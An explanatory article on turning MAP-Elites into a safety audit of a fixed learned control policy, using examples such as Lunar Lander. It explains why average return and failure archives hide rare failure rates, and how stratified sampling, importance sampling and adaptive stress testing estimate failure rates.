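# MAP-Elites archives as a safety audit of learned control policies

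## How MAP-Elites is turned from finding policies to testing one

MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) is a search algorithm that fills a grid, keeping in each cell the most extreme example it has found for that cell. Mouret and Clune (2015) presented it in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* as a way to produce many good designs at once, such as the fastest robot at every combination of height and weight. Software testers have since used it to search for different situations in which a single trained controller, left unchanged, performs badly. The resulting grid serves as a kind of safety audit and may contain failures that a good average score would have hidden.

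### Policies, episodes and the average return

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it currently observes. A *learned* control policy is usually a neural network whose weights are set by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on numerical rewards).

The example here is Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a widely used simulated benchmark in which a policy controls a spacecraft. At every step, the policy receives eight numbers that describe the craft's position, velocity, tilt, and rate of rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground. It then chooses one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left orientation engine, fire the right orientation engine, or do nothing.

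An episode is one run, which begins with the lander getting a random push at the top centre of the screen and ends when it crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. Each step earns a reward, and the *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards. The reward rises as the lander nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3, a safe landing adds 100 and a crash subtracts 100. A return of 200 or more counts as a solution.

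Developers normally report a policy's mean return over several episodes, because the return of a single episode depends partly on the push and is weak evidence about the policy. Reinforcement learning also aims to maximize expected total reward, so the mean is the obvious check on whether training worked. A single number also lets people rank policies. The mean can come from only a few runs. LLM4AD's *Control Strategy for Lunar Lander*, a benchmark task for control programs, scores each program by its average reward over five episodes.

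### The original algorithm

Before a run of MAP-Elites the user has to supply a way to score a candidate, a few features by which candidates may differ, and a division of each feature's range into intervals. The intervals make up the grid. Each feature is a *descriptor*. Other authors write "measure", "behaviour characteristic" or "feature descriptor" for the same thing, as Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *pyribs*, a paper on a software library of that name, point out. The search then goes like this:

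1. Generate a batch of candidates at random.
2. Run each candidate, and record its score and its descriptors.
3. Look up the cell to which the descriptors point. If the cell is empty, store the candidate there.
4. If the cell already has an occupant, keep whichever of the two has the better score and discard the other.
5. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy the candidate in it, and change the copy slightly. (This is mutation. Some versions also combine two parents.)
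6. Take the changed copy back to step 2, and go on until the budget of time or simulations runs out.

The candidate stored in a cell is its *elite*, and the grid and its contents are the *archive*. *Coverage* is the share of cells that are filled. Mouret and Clune define it relative to the cells that a candidate could fill, but that total is usually unknown, so many studies count the filled cells instead. A cell can stay empty because no candidate with those features exists (physics may rule out a robot of a given height and weight) or because the search failed to find one.

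Unlike in ordinary optimisation, candidates in MAP-Elites compete only within their own cell. A heavy, slow robot can therefore stay in the archive without beating a light, fast one. It may then become a parent, and its altered copies may belong in a different cell. In preliminary experiments on small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites came from parents in nearby cells. But when they traced four elites back through all their ancestors, the lineages often followed long paths across the grid.

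This also explains how the algorithm can reach cells that random sampling seldom does. Nobody can aim at a cell directly, because a candidate's descriptors are known only after it has run. If most random candidates fall near the middle of the grid, random sampling will hardly ever hit a corner, but MAP-Elites can work towards it by storing elites closer and closer to the corner and mutating them. In the same experiments, it filled more cells than random sampling did with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites belongs to a wider family of methods called quality-diversity search. Some later methods in the family replace the blind mutation of step 5 with CMA-ES, an optimiser that adapts the direction and size of its steps.

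### Fixing the policy and varying the scenario

In robotics the candidate in step 1 has typically been a policy. The search varies the weights of a controller, the descriptors record how that controller behaves, and each cell ends up with the best controller of its kind. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the machinery and change what goes into it. Their policy stays the same throughout. The candidate is a *scenario*, meaning the settings that start an episode, and the search tries to make the policy's return as low as possible. Write *b* for the descriptors, *f* for the score of a policy θ, and *R*(π, *s*) for the return of a fixed policy π in scenario *s*. Then a cell *c* holds:

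- in the original search, the policy θ with the highest *f*(θ) among those tried whose *b*(θ) falls in *c*;
- in the audit, the scenario *s* with the lowest *R*(π, *s*) among those tried whose *b*(π, *s*) falls in *c*.

A test scenario, such as an initial push or the position of an obstacle, has no behavior of its own for descriptors to capture. Mazouni and colleagues therefore describe what the policy does in the scenario, which lets testers borrow descriptors from earlier work on finding policies. Their two axes for the lunar lander, horizontal position and vertical velocity at first contact with the ground, come from a pyribs tutorial on finding different ways to land. A tester can also describe the scenario itself. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested software that helps a person steer a robot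 arm with a joystick, and one of its axes was the distance between the two objects the person might want.

Mazouni and colleagues use the return as the score that guides the search, because a pass-or-fail verdict would not distinguish an easy success from one that nearly ended in a crash. Testers still want that verdict, which is decided by a rule called the *oracle*, so they store it alongside the return and pick out the failures from the archive afterwards. They also switch off all randomness in the simulator, so that a scenario always leads to the same episode and belongs to exactly one cell.

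They describe this as the first reformulation of policy testing as quality-diversity optimisation. That seems right for policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the use of MAP-Elites to test a fixed system is older. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had already adapted it to search for scenarios in which a fixed robot algorithm takes longest to finish. *DeepHyperion* (2021) applied it to deep-learning systems such as image classifiers, to find the input in each cell that makes the system misbehave most. Later searches have extended to whatever a simulator can vary, including the ground under a walking robot in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025).

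The search can also vary how people behave. In *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, Nikolaidis (2024) imagines a kitchen robot that puts a pot back on the stove after the user has emptied it into the sink. The robot does well in tests with volunteers. Then, in a home where the stove is far from the sink, a distracted user forgets to pour out the boiling water, and the robot hits its torque limit while stretching to reach the stove and drops the full pot. Neither the distance nor the forgetfulness alone would have caused the accident. If the archive's axes are user rationality and the distance from pot to stove, the accident falls in a cell at low rationality and long distance, which the search is meant to fill.

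A tester could instead use an ordinary optimiser to find the single worst scenario. Fontaine and Nikolaidis object that this scenario tends to be easy to find and unlikely to happen, such as a user who steadily pushes the joystick the wrong way. They wanted to know how noisy a person's input can get before the assistance breaks down, which requires results for every level of noise.

An ordinary MAP-Elites archive does not show how one chosen policy behaves across the grid, because each cell may hold a different policy. Suppose a team runs MAP-Elites over lander policies and finds a safe landing in every cell. They have learned that a lander can come down safely on the left or the right, fast or slowly. But they will deploy only one policy, which has at most one entry in the archive, and the other entries describe other policies. Mouret and Clune describe the map as showing the "fitness potential"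 of each region, meaning the best performance the search has found there. The replacement rule also discards bad performances, which are the ones an auditor is looking for. A poor score in a cell means only that the search found no good policy with those features, which is useful information about the task or the search but not about the chosen policy.

Every entry in a scenario archive records a run of the same policy. An entry that contains a crash shows that the policy crashes when started that way, and anyone can replay the crash if the simulator is deterministic.

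### Four scenarios on a three-by-three grid

This example uses a fixed lander policy and the two descriptors from Mazouni and colleagues, with a much coarser grid than theirs. The horizontal position at first contact is left (below −0.3), centre, or right (above 0.3), with the landing pad at zero. The vertical speed at first contact is slow (below 0.2), medium, or fast (above 0.5). A scenario is the initial push, consisting of a sideways force and an upward force, each between −1000 and 1000. The figures are illustrative.

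Scenario 1 is a random draw, a mild push of (80, −40). The lander touches down at position 0.05 with speed 0.1, for a return of 255. The archive cell for slow, central landings is empty, so the scenario is stored there.

Scenario 2 is another random draw, (620, −300), which pushes the craft to the right and down. The craft touches the ground at 0.45 with speed 0.3, wobbles, and comes to rest upright some way from the pad, for a return of 140. The scenario fills the empty cell for right and medium.

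For the first mutation, the algorithm randomly picks scenario 2 as the parent and changes its push to (670, −340), which produces scenario 3. The lander makes contact at 0.5 with speed 0.35, so scenario 3 falls in the same cell as scenario 2. But one leg catches a slope, the craft tips over, and its body hits the ground. The return is −35, lower than scenario 2's 140, so scenario 3 replaces scenario 2. A search for good policies would have kept scenario 2 because its return is higher.

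Scenario 4 is a mutation of scenario 3, with a push of (720, −460). The lander hits the ground at horizontal position 0.6 with speed 0.7 and breaks, for a return of −130. The cell for fast impacts on the right is empty, so scenario 4 fills it.

| Speed at first contact | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | empty | Scenario 1: return 255, landed | empty |
| Medium | empty | empty | Scenario 3: return −35, crashed |
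| Fast | empty | empty | Scenario 4: return −130, crashed |

Coverage is three cells out of nine. The oracle marks two of the three elites as failures. The third is a good landing, which is possible because an elite in an audit is only the worst episode found for its cell. The search reached scenario 4 through an entry in a neighbouring cell, which served as a stepping stone. Scenario 2 is no longer in the grid, so someone who sees only the finished grid cannot tell that a push very close to scenario 3 ended in a safe landing, or whether most landings in that cell go well.

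### Failing the task and doing something unsafe

An audit's oracle determines what counts as a failure, and most published oracles test whether the policy did its job. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) explicitly defines a failure as any violation of the task specification, "e.g., crashing, falling, or missing the goal". This definition groups crashing with missing the goal, although they are quite different findings about a machine.

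In some benchmarks the failure is harmless. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) records a failure when the car takes more than 200 steps, which means only that it is late. Other benchmarks use one label for both harmless and harmful events. In the driving simulator CARLA, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) counts a "crash" when the vehicle collides with something *or* fails to reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that waits too long at a junction is counted with one that hits another vehicle. Mazouni and colleagues include a small taxi game whose oracle treats driving into a wall and trying to drop off a passenger from an empty cab as equivalent faults. The same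 happens to some extent in the lunar lander task, where both their oracle and the one in *Gimitest* (2026), a recent testing tool, count a craft that drifts out of view as a failure along with one that smashes into the ground.

A good oracle should also separate failures the policy could have avoided from those it could not. Lin and colleagues accept a scenario as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it. Kang and colleagues approximate this by giving the same scenario to a second, independently trained policy and counting the failure against the first only if the second succeeds. Neither check assesses whether the failure was dangerous.

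The opposite error, passing an unsafe episode, probably matters more for safety. If a robot arm swings a knife past somebody's hand and then sets the cup down in the right place, an oracle that checks only task success passes the episode. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot models with this sort of success indicator, which is one if the robot completed the task and zero if it did not. Some researchers test safety separately from task success. Earlier testing of learned policies in AI planning looked for states in which a policy behaves sub-optimally, and *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues) applies that methodology to safety.

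A tester can change what MAP-Elites searches for by changing only the score. Fontaine and Nikolaidis scored scenarios by the time the robot needed to finish, and they note that the score could instead be the robot's smallest distance to an obstacle. The search would then look for near-collisions, including those in runs where the robot completes its task.

Running a second oracle over an archive built on return takes less compute but is a weaker test, because the replacement rule has already discarded some episodes. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* splits the lander's return into four parts: the bonus or penalty for landing or crashing, the guidance toward the pad, and separate fuel penalties for the main and side engines. A safe landing scores 200 points more than a crash, and each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3. Other things being equal, a safe landing that burns the main engine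 for 670 frames longer than a crash therefore has the lower return. If both fall in the same cell, the archive keeps the wasteful landing and drops the crash. A tester who cares about unsafe acts would do better to score the search on them directly, or at least to log every episode.

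## What an average hides, what a grid shows, and what a failure rate needs

A policy's average return depends both on how well each kind of episode goes and on how often that kind comes up. Suppose scenarios come from some stated distribution. Write *p*(*c*) for the probability that an episode lands in cell *c* of the grid, and *m*(*c*) for the policy's mean return over the episodes that land there. Then

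average return = Σ *p*(*c*) · *m*(*c*)

where the sum runs over all the cells. A cell with a small *p*(*c*) barely moves the total, however badly the policy does in it.

A lander policy that returns 200 in 99.9% of episodes and crashes in the other 0.1%, returning −100, has an average return of 0.999 × 200 + 0.001 × (−100) = 199.7. A second policy that burns a little more fuel but never crashes and always returns 199 has a lower average, so a developer who ranks by average return will pick the policy that sometimes crashes.

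A larger penalty for crashing would not reliably expose the problem, because developers see only the mean of the episodes they ran. If a crash returned −1,000,000, the first policy's true average would fall to about −800, and nobody who knew that would choose it. But in 100 episodes this policy has a 90% chance of never crashing, and the measured average is then exactly 200 whatever the penalty. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* random episodes is 0.999^*n*, which drops below 5% only at *n* = 2,995. In general, the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is about three divided by the failure rate.

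One failure is also too few to estimate the rate well. The typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the rate, is about one over the square root of the number of failures expected in the test. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which for this policy means about 100,000 episodes.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should not deploy the car if it crashes more than once per 100 million miles, and random testing would need at least that many miles to rule out a higher crash rate with reasonable confidence.

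### What the archive computes instead

The archive keeps only the lowest return found in each cell, so it does not depend on the probabilities *p*(*c*). Fontaine and Nikolaidis define their search objective as an unweighted sum of the elites' scores over the cells, so a situation the robot meets every day counts as much as one it might meet once in a decade. A rare crash stands out in an archive because it takes up a whole cell, the same size as the cell that holds 99% of the landings.

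For the same reason, two policies can produce identical archives even though one fails a thousand times as often as the other. Suppose the only descriptor is the strength of the lander's initial push, and 2% of episodes begin with a strong push. Policy A crashes after every strong push. Policy B crashes only when a strong push comes from a narrow range of directions, which happens in one strong push out of a thousand. If the worst crash is the same for both and the search finds it, the two archives match, although policy A fails in 2 out of 100 episodes and policy B in 2 out of 100,000.

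The same thing happens with one policy at two sites. If strong pushes are a thousand times rarer at the second site, crashes are too, but the archive is unchanged. A failure rate always depends on both the policy and the distribution of scenarios. An archive can be built without specifying that distribution, which is useful when nobody knows yet where the machine will work.

It is tempting to put the elites into the formula for the average and read off a worst case. That does not work, because the true worst return in a cell may be lower than anything the search found. A single crash does not strictly prove a positive failure rate either. When pushes vary continuously, any exact push has probability zero, and the crash matters for the rate only if pushes close to it also end in crashes. (This is cheap to check by rerunning the scenario with small changes.)

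How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) separates three goals of safety validation: finding a failure, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A MAP-Elites audit pursues the first goal repeatedly, in different parts of the grid. That may be enough for a developer who wants to fix the policy, since a reproducible crash is useful however rare it is.

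Knowing that a policy can fail usually isn't enough to decide whether to deploy it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that in many domains a search can almost always reach some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver, human or software, to avoid it. If every policy has such failures, finding one does not separate good policies from bad. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the safe deployment of autonomous language-model agents depends on how often catastrophic events might occur, not on whether they can.

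### Behaviour space distortion

There is little reason to run MAP-Elites unless it fills the grid better than random testing does. The main theoretical reason to expect that it will is *behaviour space distortion*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis's term for the way scenarios drawn evenly from the space of settings crowd into a small part of the grid.

Nikolaidis gives the example of objects scattered at random on a table, with the mean distance between them as the descriptor. Nearly every scene has a mean distance close to the expected value, because a very large or very small one requires all the objects to land far apart or close together.

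The robot-arm study shows how strong the effect can be. The simulated user steers the arm through five intermediate waypoints, and the test shifts each waypoint sideways by a random amount of up to 5 centimetres. One descriptor is the overall deviation, the square root of the sum of the five squared shifts, which ranges from 0 to about 11 centimetres. The deviation stays below 1 centimetre only if all five shifts are small. Under uniform sampling, the chance of that is the volume of a five-dimensional ball of radius 1 divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube of side 10, or about 1 in 19,000. A random test of 10,000 scenarios, the study's budget, will more likely than not contain no such user. MAP-Elites can move towards such users through neighbouring cells by altering the waypoints about half a centimetre at a time.

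After 10,000 scenarios, random testing filled 22%, 48% and 42% of the cells in the study's three grids, while MAP-Elites filled 63%, 63% and 57%. An ordinary optimiser that searched for the single worst scenario did no better than random testing on two of the three grids. The gap between MAP-Elites and random testing was largest on the grid whose descriptors were the distance between the objects and the user's rationality, where one stray waypoint makes a low rationality score likely.

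These figures measure only coverage, and experiments would have to show whether the extra cells contain failures. One could also object that the crowding is informative, because a cell that random testing rarely reaches may rarely matter.

That would be right if the random scenarios came from the world in which the robot will work, but the testers drew them from a uniform distribution chosen for convenience. Real users with steady hands are surely more common than 1 in 19,000. Failures also occurred in the steady-handed region. When one bottle stood behind another, the arm stopped at the nearer one even when the user steered almost perfectly towards the farther one. Guided search thus offers some protection against a badly chosen test distribution. It offers less when a descriptor is itself one of the settings, such as wind speed, because the tester can then avoid the distortion by drawing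 the same number of scenarios from every interval.

### From a map to a rate

An archive divides episodes into cells, and a statistician can use the same division to estimate a failure rate. Let *r*(*c*) be the probability that the policy fails, given that an episode falls in cell *c*. Then

failure rate = Σ *p*(*c*) · *r*(*c*)

To estimate it, run *n*(*c*) fresh random episodes inside each cell, take the fraction that fail as the estimate of *r*(*c*), and weight the fractions by *p*(*c*). This is *stratified* estimation, and the cells are the strata. Xu and Spence (2025), in *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis*, use it to estimate how often wind pushes a high-rise steel building past given limits. When the cell probabilities are known, the variance of the estimate is

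Σ *p*(*c*)² · *r*(*c*) · (1 − *r*(*c*)) / *n*(*c*)

For a fixed total number of tests, this is smallest when *n*(*c*) is proportional to *p*(*c*) · √(*r*(*c*)(1 − *r*(*c*))). A cell gets more tests if it comes up more often or its outcome is harder to predict, and none if the policy always passes or always fails there.

In the following made-up example the cells are again strengths of the lander's initial push.

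| Initial push | Probability | Failure rate in the cell | Best share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| Moderate | 0.09 | 0.002 | 22% |
| Strong | 0.01 | 0.5 | 28% |

The overall failure rate is 0.00527. Strong pushes cause 95% of the failures, but only 1% of random test episodes include them. The best allocation raises that share to 28% and cuts the variance by a factor of 16, so 10,000 episodes give the precision of about 160,000 random ones. Dividing the episodes equally among the three cells is nearly as good, cutting the variance by a factor of 14. Xu and Spence also divide their tests equally.

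The best share of tests for each stratum depends on the failure rates the tests are meant to find, so in practice a tester starts with a pilot run and adjusts the shares. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares ways of choosing tests for language models that work with code, including one that moves tests between strata as results come in.

*ROBOGATE* (2026) also tests robot arms in two stages. It spreads 20,000 simulated pick-and-place trials evenly over the settings, then adds 10,000 where the success rate is between 30% and 70%, which is where √(*r*(1 − *r*)) is largest. This suits the paper's aim of locating the boundary between success and failure, but it would not suit estimating a failure rate, because it leaves out *p*(*c*). In the table above, half of the tests should go to weak pushes even though the policy almost never fails there, because nearly all episodes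 start with one.

This is easy when the descriptors are settings of the scenario, because the tester knows *p*(*c*) from the distribution of pushes and can draw as many strong pushes as the plan calls for. It is harder when the descriptors are outcomes of the episode, such as position and speed at touchdown. The tester cannot tell whether a push belongs in the cell for fast impacts on the right without running the episode, and does not know in advance how often that cell comes up.

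The cell probabilities then have to come from random episodes as well. According to Xu and Spence, learning the probability of a stratum as rare as 10^−*m* to within about 10% takes roughly 10^(*m*+2) runs, or a million for a cell that comes up once in 10,000 episodes. That many runs is practical for them because they define their strata by an intermediate quantity that takes far less computation than the building's final response. For the lander, measuring touchdown speed takes a complete episode, which also shows whether the craft crashed. The tester could therefore estimate the failure rate directly by counting the crashes in those million episodes.

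The log of the MAP-Elites run cannot supply the missing numbers. It may contain thousands of episodes from a cell, but most of them are mutations of scenarios that the search kept because they went badly, so the share of crashes among them depends on the search at least as much as on the policy. The theoretical case for guided search is strongest when the descriptors are outcomes or complicated functions of many settings, but those archives are also the hardest to get a failure rate from.

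### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate without dividing the scenarios into cells. The tester draws scenarios from a *proposal*, a distribution *q* under which failures are more common than under the real distribution *p*, and then corrects for the exaggeration. If a scenario is 50 times likelier under *q* than under *p*, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With *n* tests the estimate is

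(1/*n*) · Σ *p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*), summed over the scenarios *s* in which the policy failed.

This gives the right answer on average as long as the proposal can produce every failing scenario that *p* can. The choice of proposal affects how large the error in a single estimate may be. If the scenario fully determines the outcome, the ideal proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to *p*. Every test then contributes the same amount and the error is zero, but constructing this proposal requires already knowing the failure rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that methods that learn such a proposal must first find many failures to learn from.

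Uesato and colleagues consider the case in which chance also affects the episode after it has begun. If *r*(*s*) is the probability of failure from scenario *s*, the variance depends on the sum of *p*(*s*)² · *r*(*s*) / *q*(*s*), and the proposal that minimises the variance is proportional to *p*(*s*) · √*r*(*s*). For rare failures, this is almost the same as the rule for dividing tests among cells, applied to single scenarios.

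They did not know *r*(*s*), and the finished agent failed too rarely for them to learn it from those failures. One of their test agents, a simulated humanoid trained to stay upright, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for 300,000 episodes. So they trained a neural network on data from earlier in training, when the agent was worse and fell more often. The network predicts the chance of failure from a starting condition and a stage of training. To choose a test, the method draws a starting condition from *p*, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of the prediction, and repeats until it accepts one. Rejected draws take almost no compute because the method doesn't run episodes for them.

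To find failures, this kind of guidance ran the starting condition with the highest prediction in each batch. It found a failure in the typical humanoid agent after 33 episodes, while random testing took 110,000. For a simulated racing car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. Estimating the failure rate took more episodes. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the humanoid needed 15,000 episodes with importance sampling and 510,000 without, while the car needed 750 with it and 11,000 without.

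Guidance reduced the effort of finding a fall by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the effort of estimating how often falls happen by a factor of only 34. The second gain is smaller because estimating a rate requires the proposal to reach all of the policy's weak spots, while finding a failure requires reaching only one.

The researchers also used both methods to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the agents never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The agent chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

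The approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. If the network gives a low score to a dangerous starting condition, the method will seldom test it and will often underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) instead keeps correcting the predictor with test results. The predictions cannot replace the tests, though. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a similar risk score for robots and describe its output as a ranking, not a calibrated probability.

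A proposal that overlooks one way of failing can produce a wrong estimate that looks precise. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) tested several methods on an inverted pendulum that falls over, to the left or to the right, in about 2 episodes out of 100,000. The cross-entropy method, a standard way of learning a proposal, found falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average but varied little between trials, so repeating the procedure would not have revealed the error. Random testing with the same number of episodes, 50,000, produces about one fall on average, and its estimates scattered widely. The paper's own method, which lets the proposal depend on the system's state at each step, found both kinds of fall, and its estimates were 4% too low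 on average.

An archive might help here, though this is an untested suggestion. MAP-Elites spreads its search across cells, so a tester could build a proposal by placing a narrow distribution of new scenarios around each failing elite. The tester would then run fresh episodes from that proposal and weight them. Some draws should still come from *p*, because the archive may have missed failures as well.

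In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use a statistical model to learn which region of starting conditions is prone to failure. They then draw tests from a mixture of the real distribution and one that samples this region more heavily. If half of the draws come from the real distribution, no failure can count more than double. This cap lets them prove an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence after a finite number of tests.

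The gain depended on the quality of that region. On a cruise-control problem with a failure rate of 0.00845, the bound approached the true value far faster than one from random testing. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned region missed some of the failures, and the gain hardly justified the extra work. After a million tests, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for random testing and a true rate of about 0.0137.

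Another option is to keep sampling scenarios from the real distribution. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) does this and uses a classifier's predictions to cancel part of the random error. The estimate stays correct on average no matter how bad the classifier is, but failures the classifier does not predict can still be found only through ordinary random draws.

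Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models. Yang and colleagues alter a model's weights so that a rare output becomes common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. They use this for events as rare as one in a billion. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that learns where a model's few remaining errors on a nearly solved benchmark concentrate, and samples there.

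### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest way in which a system can fail. Lee and colleagues developed it while helping to validate ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that was then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. The tester begins with a probability model of the disturbances the system may meet, such as gusts of wind or the movements of another aircraft. A reinforcement-learning agent then plays the adversary and chooses the disturbance at each time step. Its reward has three parts:

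- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system failed;
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance by which the system escaped failure, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft.

Adding logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. With a large enough bonus, the adversary therefore first learns to cause a failure, and then to cause it with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find. It can use the penalty for a miss to detect when it is getting closer to a failure. Because the method needs only the simulator's random seeds and a few outputs, it can test software whose inner workings are hidden.

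This keeps the probability information that MAP-Elites discards, at least for the path it reports. It still does not give a failure rate, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing paths. A thousand failing paths, each a tenth as likely as the likeliest path, together contribute a hundred times as much to the rate as that path does.

Adaptive stress testing also lacks the variety of an archive. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to report collisions the car could not have avoided and to rediscover the same types of failure. They found a broader set of failures by building knowledge about driving into the reward. Sitorus and colleagues now apply the method to ships, using an adversary that steers several other vessels towards one equipped with collision avoidance.

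Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise disturbs the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 episodes. With a trained adversary, 94.6% of 300 episodes ended in a collision. A second method, which trains a generative model to produce dangerous but plausible noise, caused collisions in 3.1% of 300 episodes.

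The last two figures are failure rates under noise that a program learned to make harmful, so they don't measure how often the truck would crash. The noise's log probability density averaged −2,870 for the adversary and −1,491 for the generative model, whose noise was about as likely as the noise in random testing. The adversary's collisions thus came from sequences of errors that would essentially never occur under the assumed noise model, and they mostly followed a single pattern. The 2,000 random episodes without a crash are better evidence about frequency, but they show only that the rate is probably below about 0.15%.

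Even that figure, like the rate from any other method, holds only for the noise model the testers assumed. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) argues that classical importance sampling requires a reference distribution, which realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have. Warner and colleagues address this by treating their noise model as a specification of the largest errors a sensor may make at each distance. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable if smaller errors always make driving safer. But a sensor could stay within the limits and still err in the same direction for several seconds, which is quite unlike the random noise in the test.

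## Experiments by the method's proposers

Mazouni and colleagues used three simulated tasks to test whether the fuller grid that guided search produces also contains more failures. They criticized earlier tools for trying to find as many failures as possible, regardless of how similar those failures were. A developer learns little more from a hundred inputs that all lead to the same car crash than from one of them. They hoped that searching for variety would find more kinds of failure, and expected the total number of failures to stay competitive with other methods.

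### Three simulators and four ways to choose tests

In Lunar Lander, the search varies only the initial push, and the ground has the same shape in every test.

Bipedal Walker is a two-legged robot with four motorised joints that must cross an obstacle course. A scenario is a list of 15 entries, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. The policy fails if the robot's body touches the ground. The two descriptors are the robot's position relative to the goal and the tilt of its body, both averaged over the episode.

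In Taxi, the policy drives a taxi around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The researchers enlarged the grid from 5 by 5 squares to 18 by 13 so that a tester could not try every starting position. Their descriptors are the number of actions the taxi takes to pick up the passenger and the number it then takes to deliver them.

They tested one policy per environment. For the lander and the walker they downloaded trained neural networks from a public collection, and for the taxi they trained a policy themselves. Each of four methods then had 5,000 tests in which to make that policy fail:

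- Random testing drew every scenario independently.
- MAP-Elites drew its first 1,000 scenarios at random before it began to mutate elites.
- MDPFuzz, an existing tool for testing policies, also mutates earlier scenarios. It keeps a scenario for further mutation if the policy passed through a sequence of states that a statistical model rates as unlike those already seen.
- Novelty Search ignored the return altogether and looked only for new behaviour.

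Novelty Search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, is the oldest method in the quality-diversity family and uses no grid. The version in these experiments scores a scenario by its average distance, measured along the descriptors, to its three nearest neighbours, and adds it to an archive if that distance exceeds a threshold. Mazouni and colleagues had good reason to include it, because it works without a score and a pass-or-fail verdict is a poor score. Comparing it with MAP-Elites also gives some idea of how much seeking low returns contributes.

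To compare the four methods, they sorted each method's results into the same kind of grid, with 50 intervals per descriptor and 2,500 cells in total. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds and plotted the medians.

### Failures found in 5,000 tests

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing in all three environments. These are the differences from random testing:

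| Environment | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

On the lander, MAP-Elites produced about three times as many failures as random testing, which is a large difference. A fifth of its tests were themselves random draws, so the other 4,000 must have failed roughly 3.6 times as often as random ones.

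However, these figures count distinct failing inputs, not distinct defects in the policy, so two pushes that differ by a tiny amount count as two failures. A method that makes small changes to scenarios that have already gone badly will produce many such near-copies, while random testing rarely produces any. Some of the gain therefore comes from near-copies, and the total is a poor measure of how varied the failures are.

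The lander is also the environment where a tester least needs a search. Its scenarios fill a square with sides of 2,000 units, which 4,900 tests can cover with a regular 70-by-70 grid of pushes about 29 units apart. This sweep would find roughly as many failures as random testing, but it would also show directly which pushes the policy cannot handle, except in pockets narrower than the spacing. The walker has 4^15 possible obstacle courses, slightly more than a billion, and 5,000 tests cover about five in every million. Testers cannot sweep that space, so the 30% gain on the walker is probably the better guide to what MAP-Elites adds when a search is needed.

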